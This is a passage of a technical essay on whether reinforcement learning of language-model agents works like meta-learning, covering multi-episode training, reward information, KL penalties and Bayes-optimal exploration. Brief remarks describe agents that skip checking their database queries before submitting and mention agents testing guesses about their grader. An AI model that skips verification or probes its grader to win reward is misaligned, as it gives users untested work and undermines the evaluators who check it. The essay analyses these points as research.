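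The main experiments include no agent trained on the same problems one at a time, so they don't show how much training on sequences contributed. Chen and colleagues point out that if an agent can already get the maximum reward on each task from scratch, training on sequences may turn into ordinary RL. When they tested the Frozen Lake agent on simulated terminal tasks, its scores went up, but it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common.

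No published experiment appears to train an agent over several attempts at repository repair or computer use, and training time may be one reason. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary RL because the episodes in a trial have to run one after another. If a single coding rollout takes an hour, a trial of three would take up to three hours.

That gap limits what we can conclude about coding agents from these results. ORBIT's test episodes last at most nine moves in Maze and three guesses in Mastermind, so the single-episode agent has little time to fail, find out why and try again. A coding agent may do this dozens of times in one rollout, and it scores higher if it recovers. Ordinary RL on long coding tasks could therefore train an agent to learn from failure better than ordinary RL on short games does. The experiments show that single-episode training leaves out a useful skill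 in models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly in games, but they didn't measure how much of that skill is missing from a model trained on long rollouts.

### Frontier models across several attempts

Special training may matter less for the strongest models if they already adapt across attempts. Lin and colleagues found that, after ORBIT training, Qwen3-14B roughly matched the average success of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort on Maze and Mastermind. For this model size, they chose the checkpoint that did best on the test games, which favours ORBIT somewhat. The result could mean that ORBIT makes a small model unusually good, or that GPT-5.2 already had much of the same ability. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether GPT-5.2 had any multi-episode training.

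Mittal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often treated each game in a sequence as new. In one version of number guessing, the target was always one of three numbers, but the models kept starting from the middle of the range. In another, Gemini identified the range of all nine earlier targets, 1461 to 2278, but then guessed 5365 first. The models often weren't told that the games were related, so starting afresh was a reasonable default. Gemini's mistake is more revealing because it didn't use a pattern it had already identified.

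Newer models do better when the rules are unfamiliar and they know they will play again. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 20 new text games with hidden rules that often defy common sense. In one game, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Each model played a game five or ten times, saw its score after each episode, and could keep notes in files. From the first few episodes to the last few, GPT-6 Astra improved by 23.8 points (average score 56.1), Claude Opus 5.5 by 23.0 (average score 61.0), and the much weaker GPT-5 Mini by 9.2.

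Li and colleagues also tested three of the models in a simpler setup, with and without memory between episodes. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points when it could read the full record of earlier episodes, and by 0.3 when it couldn't. Claude Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points with the record and declined by 5.1 without it. Varied guessing can't explain the improvement with memory, so these two models learned from their earlier episodes.

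Agents still explored less than good human players. After a drop in score, the three best human players of each game set a new personal record in the next episode 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. Agents were also more likely to repeat much the same sequence of actions. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Claude Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, concluded that this was impossible, and went back to earlier recipes. The human players were the best of 21 to 30 people per game, so the comparison doesn't show that people in general explore better.

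Some models also learned facts about one version of a game without learning the rule behind them. When the characters and layouts changed between episodes but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast. Claude Opus 5's improvement slowed by only about 14%, and in one run it applied a rule about earlier bosses to new ones.

Carrying experience forward can also make an agent careless. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that agents with earlier attempts in context looked up less documentation on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, because they already knew how the apps worked. On BIRD, where the agent writes database queries, they increasingly submitted an answer without querying the database first. Both changes saved steps, but the second left answers untested. An outer loop that scored every attempt could discourage agents from skipping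 this check if skipping it led to more failures.

So frontier models can adapt across attempts, but we don't know where this ability comes from. It could be pretraining, ordinary RL on long rollouts, or multi-episode training that developers haven't disclosed. A developer could test whether ordinary RL is responsible by comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after a stage of ordinary agentic RL, giving each several episodes of new games like these. If the later checkpoint improved more from episode to episode, but only when it had its memory, then ordinary agentic RL would have trained it to adapt across episodes even though the objective never directly rewarded that.

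## Starting from a pretrained model and making few updates

Duan and colleagues start each RL² agent from random weights, so its ability to adapt using its memory comes entirely from the outer loop. A language agent, by contrast, can already learn from examples in its context before its first RL update. To tell whether agentic RL plays the role of the outer loop, we need to know how much it adds to that ability.

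### How much training each outer loop does

Classical meta-RL and RL training of language-model agents have overlapping ranges of policy update counts. Duan and colleagues, for example, made at most 1,000 policy updates for bandits, 5,000 for mazes and 10,000 for small random MDPs.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a pretrained model for 10,400 updates on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Training runs in which the model uses tools are often shorter. *DeepTool* (2026) limits training to 1,000 steps for a model that learns to reason with tools, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which trains a planner for robots, reports a checkpoint after 206 updates from 2,304 episodes.

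| Run | Starting point | Policy updates | Batch per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², bandits | Random weights | Up to 1,000 | 250,000 |
| RL², random MDPs | Random weights | Up to 10,000 | 250,000 |
| RL², mazes | Random weights | Up to 5,000 | 50,000 |
| R1-Zero | Pretrained model | 10,400 | 512 rollouts |
| *DeepTool* | Fine-tuned model | Up to 1,000 | 32 |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | Pretrained planner | 206 | 128 model responses |

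Duan and colleagues don't give a unit for their batch size, but software of this kind normally counts environment steps. A batch of 250,000 would then hold 2,500 trials of 100 pulls, and 1,000 updates would use 2.5 million trials. R1-Zero had more attempts to learn from, with 5.3 million rollouts, but it also has 671 billion parameters, while the bandit network had only about 200,000 recurrent weights.

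Large meta-RL agents use much more experience. AdA, the XLand agent, trained for 100 billion steps, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that it was still improving after about five weeks on 64 TPUs. AdA didn't start entirely from scratch either, because it first learned to imitate a smaller teacher that had trained for 25 billion steps. In a separate test, a student that learned from an identical network did much better than its teacher, even counting both networks' experience. So a good starting point helps in meta-RL too, but AdA's came from RL on the same kind of task.

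Before RL, a language model learns mostly from text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that trained on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion in "mid-training", which emphasized science, mathematics and code. RL came next, in runs of thousands of steps. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, one of them for coding and tool use, and consolidated them into one model. Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) describes this as the new pattern in 2026. The number of updates in any one RL run may therefore be a poor guide to the released model's training.

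RL's share of training compute has been small but is growing. DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, less than 4% of the 2.8 million it used for the base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that compute for reasoning post-training has grown much faster than compute for pretraining. That rate probably can't last much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up most of the compute budget. The leading developers don't publish how they currently divide compute between the two.

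### What a pass-or-fail score can teach

Another way to compare the two is by how much information the reward gives the outer loop. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, learning the outcome provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1, when p is 0.5. A run of 100 updates with 64 rollouts each therefore gets at most 6,400 bits from its scores, or 800 bytes. If only 10% of the rollouts succeed, the limit falls to about 3,000 bits, and at 1% it is about 520.

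Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this argument to explain why RL needs to change so little in a model. Supervised learning gets information from every token, while a policy-gradient method gets roughly one bit per episode. By this count, Thinking Machines' run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided at most 320,000 bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or one for every 126,000 parameters.

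Reinforcement learning provides less information per token than pretraining, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a token of text provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. An agent working on a task that takes a person an hour or more might write a million tokens before it receives a single bit of feedback.

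RL² had far more reward information for its size. Each pull of an arm gives up to one bit, so 250 million pulls could provide over 1,000 bits per recurrent weight. Even so, the RL signal limited what the network learned. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. The same network did as well as the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method, which showed it the right choice at every pull instead of only the payouts.

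It would therefore be surprising if a few thousand bits could build a general learning procedure from random weights. But they could still greatly change what a pretrained model does, since ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 strategies that the model can already carry out. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, argues that so few bits can matter because the reward is only about success on the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. It also argues that RL works well on language models because they start close to the behaviour it rewards, while RL from scratch had to teach everything, including perception.

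The bound also leaves out what an agent reads during a rollout. The one-bit limit applies only to the score, so an update can carry more than one bit about the environment. When a model answers a mathematics problem without tools, it writes the whole rollout itself, and the score is the only outside information. A coding agent also reads files and test logs. Suppose it reads in a configuration file that the tests are in an unusual folder, and then types the folder's name in a command. The training code masks the tool's output but not the agent's command. If the rollout succeeds, the update makes that command more likely, and the folder's name may end up in the weights.

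Scores can also be finer than pass or fail. In Mehta and colleagues' repository tasks, the fraction of 12 tests passed has 13 possible values, so it could provide up to 3.7 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that scores can be finer, that some bits are more useful than others, and that its figures are only upper limits.

More reward information doesn't always lead to a better model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) starts RL from checkpoints taken partway through pretraining and compares 5 rollouts per prompt with 64. With 64 rollouts, the model learned faster per training example, but both settings peaked at about the same level on grade-school mathematics.

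### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Some developers make the final result depend on the starting model explicitly. They choose a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before RL, and penalize the new policy π for moving away from it. For a prompt x and rollout y, the objective is

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over the new policy's rollouts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same rollouts. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets how heavily the objective counts it.

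If the model writes the whole rollout, this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

So the optimum is the reference policy with each rollout reweighted by exp(R/β). Two rollouts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. If the reference model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, and both solutions are always correct, the optimum keeps that ratio however long training continues. A rollout that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, even if it earns the highest reward.

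An agent that uses tools can't choose what the environment returns, so the reweighting applies to each of the agent's choices in turn. It uses the expected reward that follows the choice, minus any later penalty. In the earlier example of the server with two configurations, running the diagnostic raises the success rate from 0.5 to 1. If the reference model runs the diagnostic in 10% of rollouts and always chooses the right repair afterwards, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of running it by exp(0.5/β).

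| β | How often the optimum runs the diagnostic |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Practically always |

An agent that maximizes reward alone would explore whenever doing so raises its expected total reward. With a strong penalty for departing from its starting model, even a fully trained agent can explore too little because the starting model did.

In practice, the penalty is often weak or absent. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. If training had reached the optimum in each of the 26 periods, the reweightings would have multiplied, which is equivalent to dividing β by 26. So the penalty slowed the model's movement more than it kept the model near its starting point. Duan and colleagues also limit KL in RL², to an average of 0.01 per update, but they measure it from the previous policy, so nothing keeps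 the network close to its random initial weights.

*DeepTool* and *ToolAnchor* (2026), which trains agents to use tools over up to 100 turns, set the coefficient to zero. This also saves computation, because the developers don't have to run the reference model alongside the one being trained.

### What keeps the policy close without a penalty

Without the penalty, the objective no longer favours the reference model's nine-to-one ratio. Any mixture of algebra and geometry that always succeeds is optimal. The starting point and path of training determine which mixture it reaches.

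Training starts from the model's own behaviour, because each update reinforces only what the current policy has just done. The training signal also weakens as the agent improves. Once every attempt succeeds in nearly all groups, the advantages in those groups are zero, and little signal remains to move the policy further from its starting point.

Each update is also small. *ToolAnchor* uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so each update moves a weight by at most roughly 10⁻⁶. If 1,000 updates all pushed a weight in the same direction, it would move by about 0.001, compared with a typical weight size of around 0.01 to 0.02 in a large model. Most weights would move much less than 0.001 because successive updates partly cancel.

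Clipping is a fairly weak restraint on how much the model changes. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once that probability is too far from its value when the model wrote the token. *ToolAnchor* sets the upper limit at a 28% increase. But the comparison restarts with each new batch of rollouts, so ten rounds at the limit could make a token almost 12 times as likely. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek used a much looser limit that allowed a token to become 11 times as likely within one round, because lower limits cut off the learning signal for too many tokens.

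### Measurements of how far RL moves a model

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared models' weights before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven training algorithms, only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed appreciably. Training just those weights, with the rest frozen, matched the accuracy of training all of them. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices.

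Some of this sparsity may come from the way computers store weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight needs about 30 updates in the same direction before its stored value changes. A weight counted as unchanged can therefore have moved by less than the format can record.

Thinking Machines tested how small a change to the model is enough for RL. It used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns an added matrix for each layer. Each added matrix is the product of two much thinner ones, which at rank 1, the smallest setting, are a single column and a single row. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 3 million trainable numbers instead of 8 billion. On two sets of mathematics problems, RL with rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as RL on all the weights, after Thinking Machines had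 tuned the learning rate for each method.

The final change can be even smaller. Bridgewater (2026), from the investment firm's research lab, describes a way to compress what a model learned from RL into a few kilobytes. Running RL directly with so few parameters often gives worse results because the reward is sparse. The method instead trains a teacher without that restriction, then has a small student learn from the teacher's feedback on every token. So even when the final change is small, RL limited to that few parameters might not have found it.

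Small changes in weights can also produce large changes in behaviour. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers became much longer. For the comparison with meta-RL, the distance between policies is more informative than the distance between weights.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by RL or by supervised fine-tuning. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on its KL distance from the original, measured on the new task, and RL tended to keep that distance smaller.

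Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the successful attempts in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL distance from the starting model is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.9. Now suppose supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations that all use one method, which the model originally used 1% of the time. A model that copies them perfectly also always succeeds, but its KL distance is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. RL starts from the model's own successes, so it tends to end up nearer the first policy.

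These findings fit the view that RL mostly adjusts an existing learner. They don't rule out a new ability, because a model could combine familiar steps in a new way without moving far from the pretrained model. Most of the measurements come from single answers or short tasks, so they don't establish how far a long run of agentic RL moves a frontier model.

### Pretraining as the outer loop

Brown, Mann and colleagues had already applied the vocabulary of meta-learning to language models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, but they called pretraining the outer loop and in-context learning the inner loop. A passage of text might contain a list of sums, or misspelled words followed by their corrections. To predict the next item, the model has to work out the pattern from the earlier ones with its weights fixed. Pretraining rewards this ability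 over billions of passages.

In this mapping, a passage is the trial, its underlying pattern is the hidden task variable, and the context is the memory. The feedback is better than in agentic RL because the correct next token always appears in the context right after the model predicts it. Genewein and colleagues describe the same kind of meta-learning in their work on sequence prediction.

Duan and colleagues' motivation for RL² fits this mapping well. They argued that people learn a new video game faster than RL agents do because people start with a good prior, while the agents have to learn about the world from scratch. They designed the outer loop to supply that prior, which in a language agent comes mostly from pretraining.

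However, a model in pretraining never chooses what it reads next. It can still learn to draw conclusions from evidence. It may also learn to imitate people who investigate, because its training text includes debugging logs and lab reports. Agentic RL adds direct practice at choosing which evidence to gather. On this view, pretraining builds most of the inner loop, and agentic RL adjusts how the agent gathers evidence for it.

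A pretrained model that improves after a few hundred RL updates also looks like an example of MAML, the method in which the outer loop learns the initial weights. Hoppmann and Scholz describe what meta-training learns as the best prior for fast inner learning. In MAML's simplest form, the outer loop chooses initial weights θ to minimize

E[ L_M(θ − α∇L_M(θ)) ]

where L_M is the loss on task M and α is the size of the inner step. The loss is measured *after* the step, so the outer loop selects initial weights for how well they learn. Pretraining minimizes the loss at θ itself, and nothing in that objective refers to later RL. If the model then learns quickly from rewards, that is a side effect.

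Mid-training comes closer to MAML. Developers add text that resembles agents' work so that the model succeeds often enough for RL to begin, and they can adjust the mixture after seeing how RL turns out. But people make that adjustment between runs, without passing a gradient through the RL stage. MAML also returns to the same initial weights for each new task, while agentic RL accumulates its updates across all tasks. If we kept the comparison anyway, the entire RL stage would be a single inner loop, and the agent's adaptation within a rollout would be a third loop inside it.

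RL can improve a model without a distribution of tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), RL on a single mathematics problem, for up to 2,000 steps, raised a small model's score on a standard test from 36.0% to 73.6%. With only one training task, the model had no variation between tasks to learn to adapt to. Some of the gain may have come from presenting answers in the expected format, and the rest presumably drew on mathematics the model had already learned. Improvement on new tasks after RL therefore doesn't by itself show that the RL stage worked as a meta-learning outer loop.

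Researchers disagree about whether RL creates new learning ability or selects among abilities that pretraining already produced. *DeepSeek-R1* takes the first view, presenting self-reflection and verification as behaviours that emerged through RL. If so, agentic RL is itself an outer loop, and its tasks and rewards help determine what kind of learner results. If RL only selects, pretraining is the outer loop that built the learner, and the RL tasks and rewards determine which of its existing strategies the agent uses and how often.

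## When training yields Bayes-optimal adaptation

An agent's ability to adapt has an upper limit, whether it comes from pretraining or RL. An agent at this limit is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning it achieves the highest expected return given a prior over tasks and everything it has observed so far. Meta-RL theory gives conditions under which training produces such an agent. If RL on language models met the same conditions, we could use a language agent's training tasks alone to predict a good deal about how it explores.

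### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

In the POMDP that describes meta-RL, the state is (M, s), and the agent can't see the task M, but it can compute a belief b, the posterior distribution over tasks given what it has observed. If we replace M with b, the agent knows the whole state (s, b), and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, called the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. Michael Duff studied how to compute policies for it in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Learning* (2002).

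The value V(s, b) is the most reward the agent can expect from that point on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s, b) = max_a E[ r + γV(s′, b′) ]

where E averages over tasks in proportion to b, and over the possible results of action a in each task. The new belief b′ comes from Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each task by the probability that it would have produced the observed s′ and r, then rescale.

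An action can be worth taking for its immediate reward, for the state it leads to, or for the information it provides. The equation needs no separate exploration bonus because V already includes the value of information. Information raises V only if the agent can use it to earn more reward.

On the two-armed machine, s never changes, and b is just the chance that the machine is a good one. Working backwards from the last pull, without a discount, gives the chance above which the agent should pull arm 2:

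| Pulls left | Pull arm 2 if the chance of a good machine is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 38% |

An agent that puts the chance at 40% should therefore pull arm 2 if it has three pulls left, but arm 1 if it has one or two.

For most problems, including nearly everything a coding agent does, nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy. Even in a bandit with five independent arms, the agent's belief depends on the number of successes and failures on each arm, and about 47 trillion combinations can arise within 100 pulls. The Gittins index avoids tracking these combinations by scoring each arm separately. Pulling the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal if pulls continue forever and later rewards are discounted.

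### How sampled tasks stand in for Bayes' rule

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that meta-training can approximate this policy without anyone computing a posterior.

Suppose the outer loop draws 1,000 two-armed machines, half of them good, and the agent pulls arm 2 first on each. The arm pays on about 450 of the good machines and 100 of the bad ones. The agent can't tell these 550 machines apart, so it has to treat them the same way. It earns the most on average by acting as if the machine has a 450 / 550 = 82% chance of being good, which is the posterior probability after a payout. The data already reflect Bayes' rule because each task produces a given history as often as its probability implies.

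The same reasoning applies to whole trials. The outer loop draws N tasks from p(M), runs the agent on each, and adjusts the weights to raise the average return. As N grows, this average approaches E[ V(π, M) ], the policy's expected return over the task distribution. The policy can depend on the agent's history but not on M. The best such policy is, by definition, Bayes-optimal for the prior p(M), and an agent that follows it acts as if it updated a posterior.

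Prediction is the simpler case because the network's guesses don't affect what it sees next. An agent that acts generates its own data, at first with a bad policy. Ortega and colleagues therefore describe a procedure that starts with nearly random actions and gradually shifts towards the ones that look best, so the agent can learn what each action is worth before committing to any.

The argument has five premises:

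- *Representation.* Some setting of the weights produces the optimal policy, and the memory is large enough to hold the evidence that policy needs.
- *Convergence.* Training finds such a setting.
- *Prior.* The training tasks come from the distribution for which we want the agent to be optimal.
- *Evidence.* The agent observes what it needs to tell tasks apart, including the reward if the tasks differ in their rewards.
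- *Objective.* Training maximizes expected return over the whole trial.

According to Genewein and colleagues, a trained network is Bayes-optimal only if it can represent the optimal solution and training converges to that solution. Ortega and colleagues call convergence to the optimum "a very strong assumption". They add that a network's behaviour on inputs absent from training, such as longer trials, depends on how well it generalizes.

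### Problems with known solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on 14 tasks simple enough for them to compute the optimal solution. They trained ten LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on each task, with 20 steps per episode. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits.

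After training, the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from optimal. On the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards instead of individual choices, because different policies can be optimal. Separate training runs differed early on but converged to much the same behaviour.

They also tested whether the networks computed their outputs in a similar way to the optimal agent. They trained another network to translate the memory states of one agent into those of the other, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes gave different outputs, probably because the LSTMs stored more information than the task required. For an optimal predictor, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state, because only the number of heads and tails matters.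 An LSTM may keep a separate state for each sequence, and a translation can't map the optimal agent's single state to both.

The match between states is weak evidence on its own, and the match in outputs is more informative. On the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state.

Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent an optimal policy and training converges to it. They say that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks, and that learning what kind of suboptimal agent results would then require further study.

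Genewein and colleagues extended the prediction results to sequences whose statistics change without warning. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also came close to the known optimal predictors. This is good evidence that these networks can represent near-optimal predictors, but they took no actions, so the experiments did not test whether they could choose actions to gather information.

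### When optimization falls short

Convergence starts to fail on bandits with more arms and longer trials. The table gives the total reward Duan and colleagues measured for RL² and for the Gittins index.

| Arms | Pulls | RL² | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 432.5 | 437.8 |
| 50 | 500 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

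RL² can beat the Gittins index on short trials because the index is designed for trials that never end, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. RL² falls behind on long trials. In the hardest case, its gain over random pulls is 88% as large as the index's.

The same network could match the index when trained to imitate it, so better weights existed and RL didn't find them. Duan and colleagues conclude that a better outer-loop algorithm could help. The objective may also have contributed to the gap. They trained with a discount of 0.99 per pull, which gives the 500th pull almost no weight, but the score in the table counts every pull equally.

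The same reversal appears in Duan and colleagues' small random MDPs. With 10 episodes per trial, RL² earned 156.2 and the best hand-designed method earned 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best alternative earned 1,973.9. They suggest that the outer loop's problem gets harder as trials get longer.

Results on control tasks have been worse. Hoppmann and Scholz collect experiments on simulated walking robots and robot arms in which RL² improved slightly at first and then almost stopped learning. One exception was a task in which a simulated robot had to run at a target speed. RL² scored about −25 from the first episode, while MAML averaged −150.

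Hoppmann and Scholz also discuss VariBAD, a method that trains a separate network to estimate which task the agent is in and gives that estimate to the policy. In a small grid world, VariBAD explored almost optimally and earned about twice as much reward as RL² early in training. On the robot-arm tasks, its success rate fluctuated between 50% and 80%, and nobody has shown that it is Bayes-optimal on tasks that complex. The optimal score on such tasks is unknown, but RL² can't be optimal where another method with the same information earns far more reward.

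### The premises in RL on language models

The **representation** condition, that the model can represent the optimal policy, probably holds for small problems. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits. Models that learned from written-out calculations of the UCB algorithm performed about as well as the algorithm itself. The prompt listed the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm, so the models didn't have to keep count. We don't know what the optimal policy for repairing a repository looks like, so we can't say whether a model could represent it. An agent that compacts its context may also lose evidence that the policy would need.

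**Convergence** is doubtful even in favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues also trained the models by RL, in a setup that met the other premises fairly well. Each update used 64 newly drawn bandits with 50 pulls each, the agent saw its rewards, and each pull could receive credit for later rewards. On average, the trained agents did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, and they still did well in trials six times as long. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early and never return to it.

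Chen and colleagues describe this as a greedy bias. A Bayes-optimal agent sometimes gives up early too, so giving up early doesn't by itself show that an agent has failed to reach the Bayes-optimal policy. On the two-armed machine with three pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent tries arm 2 once and, if the arm doesn't pay, switches to arm 1 for good. It wrongly gives up on arm 2 on 10% of the good machines, but trying the arm a second time would lower its average winnings.

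UCB is also the wrong standard for this question, because agents can outperform it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which also trains language models on bandits by RL, treats UCB as the upper bound on performance. But RL² earned more than UCB1 on all three of Duan and colleagues' bandits with 100 pulls, and some of Chen and colleagues' agents outperformed UCB after being trained only to copy its choices. They did so by exploring less than UCB. To measure how far these agents are from Bayes-optimal, we would have to compare them with the best policy for exactly 50 pulls, which would explore too little in a trial of 300.

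On tasks where we can estimate how well a careful player would do, trained language agents can fall well short, as ORBIT's agent did on Mastermind. Ordinary agentic RL makes few updates, starts from a model with existing tendencies, and has much harder tasks, so we have little reason to expect it to converge to Bayes-optimal adaptation.

**Evidence** is incomplete, because the agent usually doesn't see its score. This doesn't invalidate the argument, since Bayes-optimality is relative to what the agent can observe, but it changes the optimal behaviour, as the sealed box did in the two-armed machine example. An optimal coding agent would investigate the repository, but it wouldn't test guesses about its grader unless it could learn from something in the sandbox which guess was right.

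The developer chooses the training objective. If the developer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, training no longer maximizes expected return. Without this division, training can maximize expected return over a single rollout, but the resulting agent would be optimal only for that rollout.

**Prior** can fail even though any method of choosing training tasks defines some distribution. That distribution can change during training, be narrow enough to memorize, or differ from the tasks users bring.

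### An agent is optimal only for its training tasks

Ortega and colleagues note that a designer can make an agent sensitive to risk by changing the task distribution in response to the agent's performance. Developers also change the distribution this way when they filter tasks by pass rate, though they do it for efficiency. The optimal policy for the filtered tasks may therefore take more or less risk than the optimal policy for the original mix.

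A change in the mix of tasks after training can matter more. Suppose an agent is trained on two-armed machines, half of which are good, and then plays in a casino where only 20% are good. It still tries arm 2 first and stays with it after a payout. This earns 0.93 on average over two pulls, while always pulling arm 1 would earn 1.2. The agent is following the strategy that was optimal in training, and it can't learn from two pulls on one machine that the mix has changed.

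*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as neutral towards *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Such an agent acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the probabilities. It is also neutral towards risk, so it is indifferent between a certain payoff of zero and an even bet on winning or losing 1.

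Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents that lack these properties by changing the experience they learn from. For example, an agent can receive signals from a group of other models, which tend to disagree in new situations, and learn from experience how to act when they disagree. Such an agent isn't Bayes-optimal, but it may be safer when the training tasks don't represent the tasks it later faces. So even if agentic RL converged to a Bayes-optimal agent, Bayes-optimality wouldn't make the agent cautious in a codebase unlike any it had trained on.

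When the task pool is small and training repeats it, the optimal policy may involve no adaptation. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in mathematics, where each prompt has one correct answer. They prove that a policy can be optimal for ordinary RL without ever trying an approach and backtracking, because it can give the answer it has learned directly.

They confirmed this by training a model with GRPO for several passes over the data while limiting its responses to 32 tokens. The model learned to state the answer without reasoning first. It eventually matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but did poorly on new problems. In Bayesian terms, the training prior left no uncertainty once the model had read the prompt, so there was nothing to explore.

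### Bayes-adaptive training for language models

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, BARL, treats the answer as uncertain during training. For each problem, the model writes five solutions. Their final answers and the true answer serve as hypotheses about which answer is correct. BARL then scores each reasoning step by how much it would help under each hypothesis, giving more weight to hypotheses the model assigns higher probability and less to those whose predicted rewards differ from the observed ones. The model can therefore get credit for trying a plausible approach and switching when the results count against it.

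In a toy problem, an agent writes a string of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and earns a reward when it writes a particular digit three times in a row. The rewarded digit is 0 or 1 in training but 2 in testing. The agent trained with ordinary RL memorized the two training solutions and failed the test. The agent trained with BARL learned to try a new three-digit combination whenever one failed. This works because a string of 29 digits is long enough to include all 27 combinations.

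The gains on real mathematics problems are much smaller. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over four benchmarks. The "progress" method is a variant of Qu and colleagues' approach, which rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely.

| Starting model | Before RL | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
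| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

BARL beat GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.9 points, but on the smallest model it needed up to 50% fewer tokens for the same accuracy. That model reflected on its work more often before RL than after BARL, even though it was far less accurate. How often an agent says it will reconsider is therefore a poor measure of how well it explores.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can earn exponentially more than the best policy that reacts only to the current state. In their example, the correct answer is equally likely to be at any of four places. A policy that can't react to reward finds it a quarter of the time, while an adaptive policy checks each place until it succeeds. The gap grows with the number of places. But the adaptive policy must see a reward at each place and be able to go back. Mathematics problems normally offer no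 such reward, so BARL has to build a substitute during training from the model's own probability of giving the correct answer.

A coding sandbox is closer to the example because the agent can run a test, see it fail and try something else. Zhang and colleagues leave coding and agentic tasks to future work, so we don't yet know whether the advantage would be larger there.

### Pressure without optimality

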